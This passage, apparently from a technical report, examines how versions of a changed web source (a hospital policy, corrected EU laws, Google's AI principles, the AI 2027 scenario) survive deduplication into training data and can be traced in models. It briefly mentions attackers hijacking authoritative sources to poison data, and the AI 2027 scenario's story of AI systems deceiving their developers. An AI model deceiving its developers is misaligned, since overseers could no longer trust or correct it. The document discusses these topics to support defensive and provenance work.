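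### A checklist for high-ranked sources

Bulk filters can't tell whether a well-written policy is the one its publisher approved. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on hidden faults in AI models, calls for methods to detect when attackers hijack authoritative sources. For the few sources at the top of the proposed ranking, a developer can do much of this by hand:

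1. Fetch the page from two different networks, once under the crawler's own name and, if the site's rules allow it, once through an ordinary browser. Tarpits send their mazes only to visitors they take for crawlers, so a difference may reveal one. Look for a recent copy in an independent archive too.
2. Compare the text with the last version the developer accepted. Check whether the domain has changed hands since then, because the new owner of a lapsed domain can keep a false page online for months.
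3. Hold back any new wording and fetch the page again before using it. One day is a reasonable minimum for a wiki with active editors. For a page that only its owner watches, a week or two is safer, though no study has measured the best delay.
4. Have a person read every difference in context. If the change affects a duty or a permission, ask the publisher to confirm it, using contact details saved before the change.
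5. Record who approved the new version and when, and keep the old one.

A valid signature from the publisher can replace the request for confirmation, but someone should still read the change.

A program can safely highlight the changed words, but a person should judge what they mean. Zhang and colleagues' annotation results support using a human reader for that judgment. Their three annotators agreed almost perfectly on which documents contained errors, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16 to 0.57 against the human labels. The task was to find errors in technical text and code, so the models might do better or worse on policies.

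Suppose the developer finds the hospital's change to *should* on 3 March. The developer gets the new wording over both networks, the archive's latest copy still has *must*, and the domain has the same owner. The developer keeps the old version in its dataset for two weeks, then fetches the page again and still finds *should*. A reviewer sees that the edit weakens a duty and calls the hospital, which confirms that it made the change. If an intruder had made the edit, the call would probably have exposed it, even though the page had passed every automatic check.

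## Finding out which version a dataset or model contains

The hospital can confirm by phone which policy is in force, but not which one a finished dataset contains. Deduplication software may have kept one wording and removed the other months earlier, without anyone reading either. It is even harder to find out which version a trained model learned from, because a model's parameters don't include a list of the texts that shaped them.

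### How a reversed policy passes as a duplicate

Suppose a 1,000-word policy includes the rule "Staff may not share a record without consent", and someone deletes the word *not*. Assume again that no five-word run occurs twice and that the change is somewhere in the middle. Five of the original's 996 runs contain *not*. The shortened text has 995 runs, four of which join words from either side of the gap. The other 991 runs appear in both texts, so their Jaccard similarity is

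J = 991 / (991 + 5 + 4) = 0.991

Deleting one word from the middle of an n-word text gives a similarity of 1 − 9/n between the two versions, which is below 0.8 only if the text has fewer than 45 words. A filter with a threshold of 0.8 could therefore treat almost any full-length policy as a duplicate of the same policy with a *not* deleted, even if the deletion reverses its meaning. The filter may keep either version.

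The same filter can keep two versions of a text that mean the same thing. If an editor corrects 23 typos scattered through the 1,000 words, the similarity falls to 0.79 and both versions stay in the dataset.

A second check may not help. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that finds candidate pairs with MinHash and then compares most of them by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Deleting *not* is one edit in a thousand words, so the reversed policy would very likely still be matched as a duplicate. The pipeline's designers wanted speed at large scale and accepted some false matches.

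### Which wording survives

The best measurements of which version a deduplicator keeps come from code, because code repositories save every edit. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, ran a widely used deduplication script from the BigCode project on the full histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories. The script compares five-token runs, and the main test used a similarity threshold of 0.7. It kept the current version of only 52% of files. In ten older repositories with long histories, the figure was 40%.

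The script keeps whichever version comes first in its input, and Chopra had sorted the versions by digest, so the choice was effectively random. Keeping the newest version in each group raised the share to 94% in both sets and made the datasets only slightly larger. No one has published a similar measurement for policies, but a developer that has kept capture dates can also select the newest version. It should give priority to copies from the publisher's own address and then compare dates, because other sites may repost an old version later.

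The script also groups versions in chains. If the first version resembles the second and the second resembles the third, all three fall into one group, even if the first and third differ greatly. If a hospital weakened its policy a little every year, only one version could survive, and it could come from any point in that history.

Other pipelines produce different results:

- *PUFFER* (2026) describes a system that compares each new batch of data with an index of everything already processed. If a developer discards whatever matches the index, the older wording always wins.
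- *InfiMM-WebMath-40B* (2024) removes near-duplicates within each crawl and between neighbouring crawls, then removes repeated addresses within each year. Versions from different years can both survive.
- *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that copies of one page from different crawls can differ just enough to escape the near-duplicate filter.

A developer therefore can't infer the surviving version from the fact that it deduplicated its data. It has to look.

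### Searching a dataset for a version

The simplest method is to search the dataset for a sentence that differs between the versions. Infini-gram, a search index for text, can count every exact occurrence of a phrase among trillions of tokens. For the hospital's policy, a developer would search for the sentence once with *must* and once with *should*.

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) used infini-gram to count sentences from novels in two public training sets and found several problems. A different quotation mark or line break prevents a match, so every count is a minimum. A failed query can look the same as a true zero, so each batch of searches should start with a sentence known to be in the data. Long passages rarely match because copies differ in formatting, and a 140-word paragraph typically returned nothing. Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words.

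Searching for the digest of a whole page would miss most copies of a rule. Chopra found that the text of a typical bug fix reappeared in 18 later versions of the files it changed, each with a different digest. A sentence in a policy can likewise stay the same through many edits to the rest of the page.

### Finding a model's effective cutoff

Without access to the dataset, a researcher has to test the model. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what a model has learned. It can differ from the developer's stated cutoff, and one model can have a different effective cutoff for each source.

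The test uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. A model usually has lower perplexity on text that resembles its training data.

Cheng and colleagues collected 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and saved a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the most extreme 5% of scores in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

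The tested models are now several generations old, but the results show how different versions of a source get into a model. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo had an effective cutoff of March 2020, which matched the Wikipedia dump in their training data. RedPajama's training data included a dump from March 2023, but the model best predicted articles as they stood in mid-2019. FalconRW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites gave the model an effective cutoff of around January 2020.

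To explain the mismatches, the team searched the training data for copies of the articles. They counted a text as a copy if it was within 20% of some monthly version by edit distance, and dated it to the month of the closest version. A developer could use the same method to date reposts of a policy. The team found two causes of the mismatches.

The first was near-duplicates that deduplication had missed. FalconRW's data had two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their citation numbers, because someone had added a reference earlier in the article. In the passage Cheng and colleagues print, a number changes roughly every 25 words. Changes that frequent reduce the similarity to about 0.67 by the five-word measure, so a filter set at 0.8 would keep both copies. Some exact copies had also survived, including one article that appeared ten times in RedPajama's crawl data.

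The second cause was old text in new crawls. A crawl from 2023 contained versions of Wikipedia articles dating back to 2016, presumably because other sites had copied them and never updated the copies. More than 80% of the Wikipedia texts in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Developers can't easily filter such pages by age, since most servers don't send a last-modified date.

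The number of copies seems to strongly affect which version of a document a model learns. The dataset behind Pythia deliberately included its Wikipedia dump three times. When Pythia's developers trained another set of models on deduplicated data, the effective cutoff was earlier. A developer that wants a model to learn the current wording of a document may therefore need to repeat it in the training data, especially if old copies are common on the web.

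### Tests on newer models

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, repeated the Wikipedia test on five newer models and compared it with a simpler test based on grammar. They gave each model the words "In 2019 there", then the same words with other years, and checked whether it expected *was* or *is* to follow. The first year for which the present or future tense is more likely counts as the model's current year. These are some of the results:

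| Model | End of training data | Best-predicted version of Wikipedia | Current year by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |

Van Adrichem and colleagues treat both tests as ways to estimate when a model's training data ends. The verb test does this much better, with an average error of 0.85 years across 13 models, against 2.71 years for the Wikipedia test. But the tests may be measuring different things. The verb test could date OLMo 2 1B to 2023 even if the model had learned the 2018 text of Wikipedia best. The Wikipedia test is more relevant to finding which version of a document a model learned, but its articles stop in April 2023, so it could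 not have returned a later date for any model.

Both tests need the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which closed models generally don't provide. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by asking models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looking for dates at which the answers got worse. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had a stated cutoff of July 2024, but its answers were worse for events from September 2023 onward. Claude Sonnet 4's answers worsened slightly from February 2023 and sharply from December 2024, a month before its stated cutoff.

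Pęzik and colleagues suggest that multiple drops may reflect different stages of training. However, at least 11 of the models they tested, from nine companies, had their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023. The companies may have used similar web data, but the drop could also have occurred because the benchmark's questions became harder at that point.

The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so the effective cutoffs of the leading models of late 2026 are unknown. A model with an old cutoff for Wikipedia will also not necessarily recite old rules. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current and superseded medical guidelines. The models' accuracy on the superseded versions was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current ones. Medical guidelines may differ from Wikipedia because new guidance attracts more discussion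 than the text it replaces.

### Why one sentence is not enough

The Wikipedia test averages over many articles. Cheng and colleagues got consistent results with 100 articles but less consistent ones with 50, so the method can't date an individual policy.

Nik Khah's results suggest that comparing how well a model predicts the hospital's sentence with *must* and with *should* would not show which version it was trained on. In more than 90% of pairs, models predicted a novelist's original sentence better than a copy with one word changed, but the gap was about the same whether the original had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times. The models were responding to the author's choice of words rather than recalling the sentence. In the hospital's case, a model could predict *must* better simply because the word is more common in rules about patient records.

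Comparing the sentence across two models removes some of this problem, since the wording is the same for both. When Nik Khah compared models from two families this way, the model whose training data had more copies of a sentence predicted it slightly better. The rank correlation was only about −0.08, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect one. Memory seemed to have a clear effect only for sentences with more than about 1,000 copies, such as famous quotations, and a hospital's policy almost certainly has fewer.

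Even a word-for-word recital is imperfect evidence that a model was trained on a passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, deleted passages that a model could complete exactly from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some of the deleted passages had near-duplicates in the remaining data, and others followed a pattern that a model could continue without having seen them. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly overlapped with the original ones, the share fell to about 1%.

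*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-duplicates of a training text should count as part of the training data, because the model was trained on the same content. This definition makes sense in a copyright dispute but is wrong for versioning, because a policy and its reversal can be near-duplicates. The policy would then count as training data even if the dataset contained only the reversal.

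### Tracing an output to training text

With the training data in hand, a researcher can start from something the model wrote and look for its source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. For one of them it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The search has five steps:

1. Find the longest pieces of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data.
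2. Keep the pieces that are least likely to occur by chance, usually long ones with uncommon words.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each piece.
4. Merge overlapping pieces and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how closely they match the question and the answer.

The process takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. For most web documents, the user can also see the original page's address.

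If an answer includes a phrase found in only one version of a policy, OLMoTrace can show that this wording was in the training data. A version that doesn't appear in the results may still be in the training data, because the tool shows only ten random documents when a phrase has more than ten matches. The tool's developers also warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

Influence estimates try to measure causes. They approximate how much worse a model would predict a sentence q if a training text z had been missing:

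influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a text, and ∇L measures how that error changes with small changes in the model's parameters. H is the curvature of the average training error around the trained parameters. The score is high when learning from z would also improve the prediction of q. H is too big to compute for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

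Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on small models. They trained one model with the sentences that supported particular facts and a second without them. For facts that only the first model learned, they checked whether the estimates pointed to those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best figure was 26%. Many of the other sentences mentioned only one half. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% on one.

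An influence estimate for the hospital's rule might therefore point to other pages about patients and records. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) likewise found that the texts that most influence an answer often don't state it, although the two kinds of text overlap more as models grow.

Attribution is especially hard for versions. If ten law firms reposted the January policy, removing any one copy would change the model very little, so each copy could get a low score even if the model learned the rule from them collectively. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant documents make attribution less accurate. A developer would do better to score all copies of a version as a group, though no one has shown that this can distinguish two versions that differ by a word.

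Outsiders can't use either approach when the training data is closed. OLMoTrace requires an index of the full training data, and influence estimates also require the model's parameters. The developer of a closed model has the data and the parameters, and could run searches for others. For example, a hospital could submit two wordings of its policy and learn how many copies of each the dataset contained, without the developer having to publish it.

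### When a machine has rewritten the source

Suppose a developer uses a language model to rewrite web pages, and it changes "Staff must ask a patient before sharing a record" to "Patients have to give permission before anyone passes on their records." The new sentence keeps the meaning but shares no five-word run with the original. A search for the original wording finds nothing, and the digest is different.

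Even small changes can defeat exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

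Rewriting can also make versions harder to tell apart. A model that paraphrases the March policy might change "should ask" to "need to ask", which is closer to the January rule. If the model learned the January policy in its own training, it may also add details from it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, describes text from such models as a second layer of unknown sources, because the developer often can't tell what the rewriting model learned from.

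The link between a rewritten text and its source should be recorded during rewriting, because no reliable method can restore it later. The record should include the source's digest, the name and version of the model that rewrote it, and the instructions given to the model. For high-ranked sources, keeping the original wording may be simpler.

### Diagnosing an outdated commitment

Suppose that in December 2026, nine months after the hospital changed *must* to *should*, a chatbot tells a patient that staff must ask before sharing a record. When the patient objects, it insists that this is the hospital's rule. At least five explanations fit:

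| Explanation | Without version records | With version records |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot fetched an old copy of the policy | Turn off retrieval and ask again | The retrieval log identifies the copy and its date |
| The training data contained only *must* | No test can confirm it | A search finds *must* but not *should* |
| The training data contained both, but mostly *must* | No test can confirm it | A search counts the copies of each |
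| The model never learned this policy and gave a typical hospital rule | Ask about an invented hospital; the same answer supports this explanation | A search that finds neither wording supports it, but could miss a paraphrase |
| Post-training taught the model to favour consent | Ask what the rule ought to be; a strong preference for *must* supports it | The post-training examples show what the developer taught, but not whether it caused this answer |

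Without records, an outsider can test for retrieval and gather hints about the last two explanations, but can't tell whether the training data contained one version or both. The developer can check this if it kept records, but records can't prove that the old page caused the model's answer, because the model may have seen the page and learned nothing from it. Records are more useful for ruling out explanations. If the dataset contains only *should*, for example, the developer can stop looking for an old copy in it.

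Researchers have tried to separate some of these causes by testing only the models. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes stale recall, in which a model gives an answer that used to be true, from confabulation, in which it makes one up. The study covers six open models and uses a single training cutoff for each to decide which facts had changed since training. Effective cutoffs can differ considerably from stated ones, so some facts may be mislabeled.

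Another test is to show the chatbot the current policy and ask again. If it changes its answer, the old answer probably came from outdated information. If it still says *must*, the result is hard to interpret, because the chatbot may be repeating an old fact rather than expressing a commitment to consent. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested nine models on official customs documents from Bangladesh and found that they often stuck to a confident answer from training even when given the correct text.

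The right response depends on the cause. If the search index contains an old copy of the policy, the developer needs to replace it. If the training data contains an old copy, the developer needs to add more copies of the current policy to the next training run. If the model favours consent because the developer taught it to, its general preference may not need correcting, and it may only need to distinguish more clearly between what the hospital requires and what would be best. A developer that misidentifies the cause could train the model to give less weight to patients' consent when the only fault was an out-of-date page.

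## Deciding what to do when a source is corrected, revised or deleted

A developer that finds an old wording in its dataset has to decide whether to replace it, label it or leave it alone, depending on why the publisher changed the text. Readers should never have relied on wording that the European Union fixes with a corrigendum, a notice that corrects an error in a published law. But a company's old principles were an accurate account of its policy until the company rewrote them.

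### How often corrections reach training data

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, compared official corrections with four public training datasets in October 2026. The corrections came from EU law, internet standards and science, where institutions publish them in machine-readable lists. Before each step, Gracia wrote down the question, method and a prediction, then timestamped a digest of the plan in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results.

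| Field | Dataset | Items searched for | Found uncorrected or still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts | 2,082 corrected errors | 1,989 (95.5%) |
| EU law | FineWeb-2, French and Italian web pages | 1,764 corrected errors | At least 124 (7.0%) |
| Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb, English web pages | 2,321 corrected errors | At least 60 (2.6%) |
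| Science | peS2o, a collection of scientific papers | 38,422 retracted papers | About 12,229 (32%) |

The 95.5% is less surprising given that EurlexResources contains laws as first published, and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files checked. A corrigendum doesn't alter the original publication, so anyone who copies only the originals also copies their errors. The search could also distinguish the wrong wording from the right one for only 70% of the corrections whose law was in the dataset.

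Many of the errors are trivial, but some reverse or weaken a duty. In a random sample of 100, Gracia classed 46 as serious because the correction changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, the most debatable class, leaves 20. The French text of a directive on drivers' working time required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. The Italian text of the database directive had "obtaining, verifying *and* presenting" instead of "*or* presenting", a one-word change of the same kind as the hospital's *must* and *should*.

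Of the 124 errors found in FineWeb-2, 113 were on pages outside the EU's own websites, and the owners of those pages may never see a corrigendum. The count of 124 is close to a minimum because Gracia read at most five candidate pages for each error, though a further check lowered it to about 116.

The result for internet standards is weaker. It is based on pages crawled more than a month after someone first reported the error, and only 2 of the 60 errors also appeared in corrected form on a later page. When Gracia counted from the last update to each correction instead, only 2 errors remained in total, mostly because the standards body had updated many entries during a migration in 2019.

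For science, Gracia matched the titles and years of papers retracted before December 2022 and got 12,651 matches. A check of 150 further cases found 145 correct, which gives the estimate in the table:

12,651 × 145/150 ≈ 12,229

In a checked sample of 145 retracted papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the corpus. Not all retracted papers are false, so the reason given in a notice is useful as well as the fact of the retraction. Among the raw matches, the notices cite errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%, and a plagiarised paper can report a sound result. Notices can also get lost later. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) warns that citations may still carry misinformation into training data after editors have corrected them for human readers.

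### Tests on models

Gracia then asked five models, with between 7 and 235 billion parameters, 59 questions about the serious legal errors. In 167 of the 295 answers, the models gave neither version. They gave the erroneous version in 45% of the other answers, and said they didn't know in only one of the 295.

That 45% could mean the models had learned the errors or were guessing. To find out more, Gracia showed them both passages and asked which one applied.

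| What the model saw | Share choosing the corrected version |
|---|---|
| The question only, counting answers that chose a version | 55% |
| Both passages | 53.4% |
| Both passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| Both passages with dates, and labels for the original and the corrigendum | 92.9% |

Without date and status labels, the four larger models picked whichever passage came second in 82% to 95% of cases, so their choices depended mostly on order rather than on which version was right. With labels, they chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, while the smallest model did so 65% of the time. The labelled test was easy because the prompt explained that one passage came from a corrigendum, but it still shows that a date and a status can identify the right version when the wording alone can't.

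Gracia proposes adding the same information to datasets, as a field that links each document to its correction, erratum or retraction notice. The EU, the standards body and the scientific registry Crossref already publish the necessary data. But Gracia tested labels only in prompts, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on labelled documents would prefer the corrected version. It also doesn't show that the models' wrong answers came from these datasets. A model trained on legal texts preferred the erroneous wording in 53.0% of pairs, compared with 54.6% for the model it was built from, although Gracia had predicted that the legal model would prefer that wording more often.

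The main weakness is that one AI model, Claude, made all the readings and classifications. A law student reviewed the published examples and a few answers, and several checks failed before Gracia changed the method or measured the error. Gracia also co-founded the company that makes the measurement software. The EU law result is the most reliable because it follows directly from how the dataset was made. A developer shouldn't expect models to fill the gap on their own. Thelwall (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* that three open models wrongly denied more than 80% of retractions.

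### Four policies for changed sources

The simplest policy is for a developer to keep only the latest version of each source. Readers would usually want this, because a patient who asks about the hospital's rules needs the rules in force. It also keeps old wordings from conflicting with new ones in training, and lets the developer respect a publisher's decision to withdraw a text. But the latest version may not be the best one. If a company quietly drops a promise, a developer with this policy helps the company make the promise disappear. The developer also loses the evidence it would need to explain an older model's answers.

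A second policy is to keep the version the developer used and record it. This makes it possible to check a model's history, including the basis for any principles adapted from outside texts such as Apple's terms of service. Developers need the same kind of record for their own guidelines, and when they revise those guidelines they also have to decide what to publish. But the policy doesn't help developers choose data for the next model. If they apply it mechanically, they get a collection like EurlexResources, which reproduces laws along with their errors.

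Keeping all versions, with dates and status, avoids both problems. A model could learn what a rule used to be, what it is now and when it changed, and Gracia's labelled test suggests that capable models can use such information. But text extraction can remove a date, and deduplication can remove the version it belongs to. If the labels are lost, keeping all versions makes matters worse, because the older versions can outnumber the current one. For example, when a policy has five versions and each appears once in the training data, the current one makes up only a fifth of the copies, and the developer would have to include it four times to match the older ones. Keeping all versions also conflicts directly with a person's request to delete a text.

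The last policy is to exclude unstable sources. In a crawl of billions of pages, losing a few million that keep changing makes little difference, and many of them will be spam, generated text or sites under new ownership. Exclusion is also the only one of the four policies that doesn't require deciding which version is right. But sources often change because someone maintains them. A strict rule would remove Wikipedia, the journals that retract bad papers and every developer's guideline document, while keeping abandoned pages whose errors nobody has fixed.

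The policies conflict less once a developer treats storing a text and training on it as separate decisions. The developer can store every version of a high-ranked source but train mostly on the current one. For most of a crawl, it is enough to keep the latest version and record its address and capture time. Excluding a source makes sense if it changes often and the developer can't verify it, but not just because it changes. The developer should always record which version it used, because it can't reconstruct that later.

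### Correction, change of mind or concealment

Which version should be in the training data depends on whether the change was a correction, a change of mind or concealment. Corrected text was wrong from the start, whereas text revised after a change of mind was a true statement of the publisher's view at the time. Concealment means changing or deleting a text so that readers won't find out what it used to contain.

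Captures rarely prove why a publisher changed a source, but a developer can check whether the publisher announced the change, whether the announcement describes what was removed, and whether the old text is still available. The developer should also ask whether anyone besides the publisher has a stake in the record. The following cases apply these checks to a widely copied scenario, a company policy and a personal post.

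### A forecast edited after people had copied it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Part of its story concerns AI systems that deceive their developers. It is closer to a forecast than a manifesto, but public writing about AI of this sort could influence a model's behaviour. Kokotajlo and colleagues have documented several changes to it.

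The smallest change is a paragraph added to the foreword in November 2025. Some news reports had implied that the authors were confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as human experts, would arrive by 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says they never were, and that the new paragraph is meant to make this clear. A copy of the scenario on a consultant's personal site still lacked the paragraph in July 2026.

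Other changes fixed mistakes in the forecasting model published alongside the scenario. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* concedes "a few outright errors". Fixes prompted mainly by two outside critics moved one author's median date for an AI that can outperform the best human programmers from August 2027 to November 2029. One bug accounted for nine months of that shift. The estimated chance of such a system by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

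The authors also changed their minds as new evidence came in. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 when the scenario appeared and December 2030 by January 2026. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), two authors then moved their forecasts for superhuman programmers earlier again in the first months of 2026.

The team has issued one clarification and one correction to this document, and has changed its views several times. None of these changes looks like concealment. The team put a revised forecast online before announcing it, but later apologised, and it has paid critics for finding errors. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* offers $100 for each error and at least $250 to anyone who changes the authors' minds about an important forecast.

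The authors have the best claim to explain what they believed, and the critics have a claim to credit for the corrections. Readers of the news reports have a stake too, because editing the foreword doesn't change those articles. A developer that replaced the April 2025 text with the latest version would still train on press accounts of the original and on personal copies like the consultant's.

The best treatment is to keep the original scenario with its date and link the later foreword and the response to critics. A developer that only wants to shape a model's values needn't do much more, because moving a forecast by two years hardly changes how the AI systems in the scenario behave, even though it matters a lot to a reader planning a career. Excluding the scenario as unstable would be a poor choice, since it would punish authors for inviting corrections.

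### Google's weapons pledge

In June 2018 Google published seven principles for AI and a list of four applications it would not pursue. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that the pledge followed months of controversy over Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. That April, thousands of employees had signed a petition against Google's involvement.

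On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the principles. The new ones have no list of excluded applications, although parts of the old list survive elsewhere:

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | What the current principles contain |
|---|---|
| Technologies that cause overall harm, with an exception where benefits substantially outweigh risks | A general test that likely benefits should substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
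| Weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people | Nothing equivalent |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | Nothing equivalent |
| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Human oversight to align with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |

This was a change of mind, and Google gave reasons for it. Its announcement, *Responsible AI*, cites the wider use of AI and global competition, and argues that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. The following year, Google (2026) said the update reflected its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks". Google had allowed for such changes in its 2018 post, which promised to adapt its approach over time.

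However, Google disclosed the change poorly. The announcement describes the new principles but doesn't mention that Google removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) used screenshots of the earlier page to establish the removal. Google's *Our AI Principles*, as captured in August 2026, has neither a date nor a list of earlier versions.

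Google left the 2018 post online, which counts against the charge of concealment. A capture from April 2024 shows the original text without a notice. By 5 February 2025, Google had added a line at the top that read "We've made updates to our AI Principles." Readers could follow the link and compare the two texts, but they would have to notice for themselves that the pledge was missing. The fairest description is that Google announced it had changed its principles but did not mention the most controversial change.

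Deduplication could easily remove that one-line notice from a training set. The notice adds 16 words to a post of roughly 1,100, so the two captures have a similarity of about 0.98 by the five-word measure. A near-duplicate filter would keep only one of them, and if it kept the 2024 capture, the model would learn the pledge with no sign that Google had replaced it.

Even a rule that prefers the newest copy on the publisher's own site can fail here. Captures show that Google's *AI Responsibility*, on its developer site for China, still had the full pledge in English and Chinese in July 2026, with no notice. The Chinese version of the 2018 post, Pichai's *Google 的AI* (2018), had no notice in March 2026 either. A Google post from 2020, still online in August 2026, refers to the principles as a guide to applications Google will not build. A developer therefore needs to record one authoritative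 address for each important document rather than accept any page on a Google domain.

Google is the final authority on its current policy, but not on what it promised in 2018. The employees who petitioned and the people whom the excluded weapons or surveillance might affect have a claim to an accurate record. In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), EPIC, an American privacy group, called the revision a broken promise. Google could answer that a company may revise a policy when circumstances change. A model can describe that dispute accurately only if its training data includes both versions and their dates. The latest version alone would omit the pledge in dispute, and the 2018 version alone would imply that Google still makes it.

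### A deleted personal statement

Suppose a nurse at the hospital wrote a blog post in 2024, under her own name, about her treatment for depression. In it she argued that a chatbot should always offer a distressed person the chance to speak to a human. She deleted the post in 2026 without explanation, after a crawler had copied it.

When a private person deletes a post about her health, the developer can't tell why. She may have found a mistake, changed her view or worried about a future employer. Even if she wanted to hide the post, she would have done nothing wrong, because she has no duty to keep a permanent public record of her health. She has by far the strongest claim to decide what happens to the post. Any colleague or relative it describes also has a claim, and may never have agreed to its publication.

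The developer should leave the post out of the next training run whether or not the nurse makes a legal request. Personal experience can teach a model something that policies leave out, which is a reasonable argument for including such writing in general but a weak one for keeping this post. Many other people have argued for human support in a crisis, so removing one document will barely affect the model.

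The answer depends on the author's role. If the hospital's chief executive had written a post promising never to sell patients' records and then deleted it, patients would have good reason to want the promise preserved. The developer could keep it as a withdrawn statement, with its date. Treating every deletion alike would either expose the nurse or help the chief executive escape a commitment. A person should decide cases that fall between the two, such as a nurse who later runs for office.

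A dead link alone is weak evidence of the author's wishes, and developers can't investigate every deleted page in a crawl. They can, however, recheck the URLs of personal posts by named authors that they select for midtraining or post-training, and offer a simple way to request removal.

### Changing a model after training

Replacing a document in a dataset has no effect on a model that has already trained on it. The quickest remedy is to supply the current text when the model answers, and Gracia's results suggest that a clear label helps. If that isn't enough, the developer can train the model further, try to make it unlearn the old text, or wait for the next model.

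Further training works best when the developer knows what behaviour it wants. For example, the developer could write examples in which a chatbot explains the hospital's new rule correctly, including its date. Baines and colleagues' dispatcher experiment suggests that a small set of examples can be enough, but that the developer has to test what the model does as well as what it recites. The developer should also test related cases, because training a model to accept *should* for one hospital's records policy might make it less careful about consent to surgery.

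Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular texts from a trained model. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. Retraining from scratch without the texts would achieve this, but at the full cost of training. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. A common approach is to minimise

L(keep) − λ × L(forget)

where L is the model's average error in predicting a set of texts. Minimising the whole expression keeps errors low on the texts the model should retain and raises them on the texts it should forget. The number λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too low, the old text survives, and if it is too high, the model gets worse at other things.

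Training a model to forget a text is poorly suited to handling versions of the same source. The hospital's January and March policies are almost identical, so training the model to forget one and keep the other means training it to both forget and keep nearly every sentence. Examples that contrast the two rules are a more direct way to change the one word that matters.

Measurements also suggest that unlearning often hides information instead of removing it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general ability.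 The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Newer methods may do better, but a developer should run tests like these before relying on one.

Even removing one document perfectly would not guarantee a change in the model's behaviour. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it. A model can also infer the hospital's old rule from other hospitals' policies.

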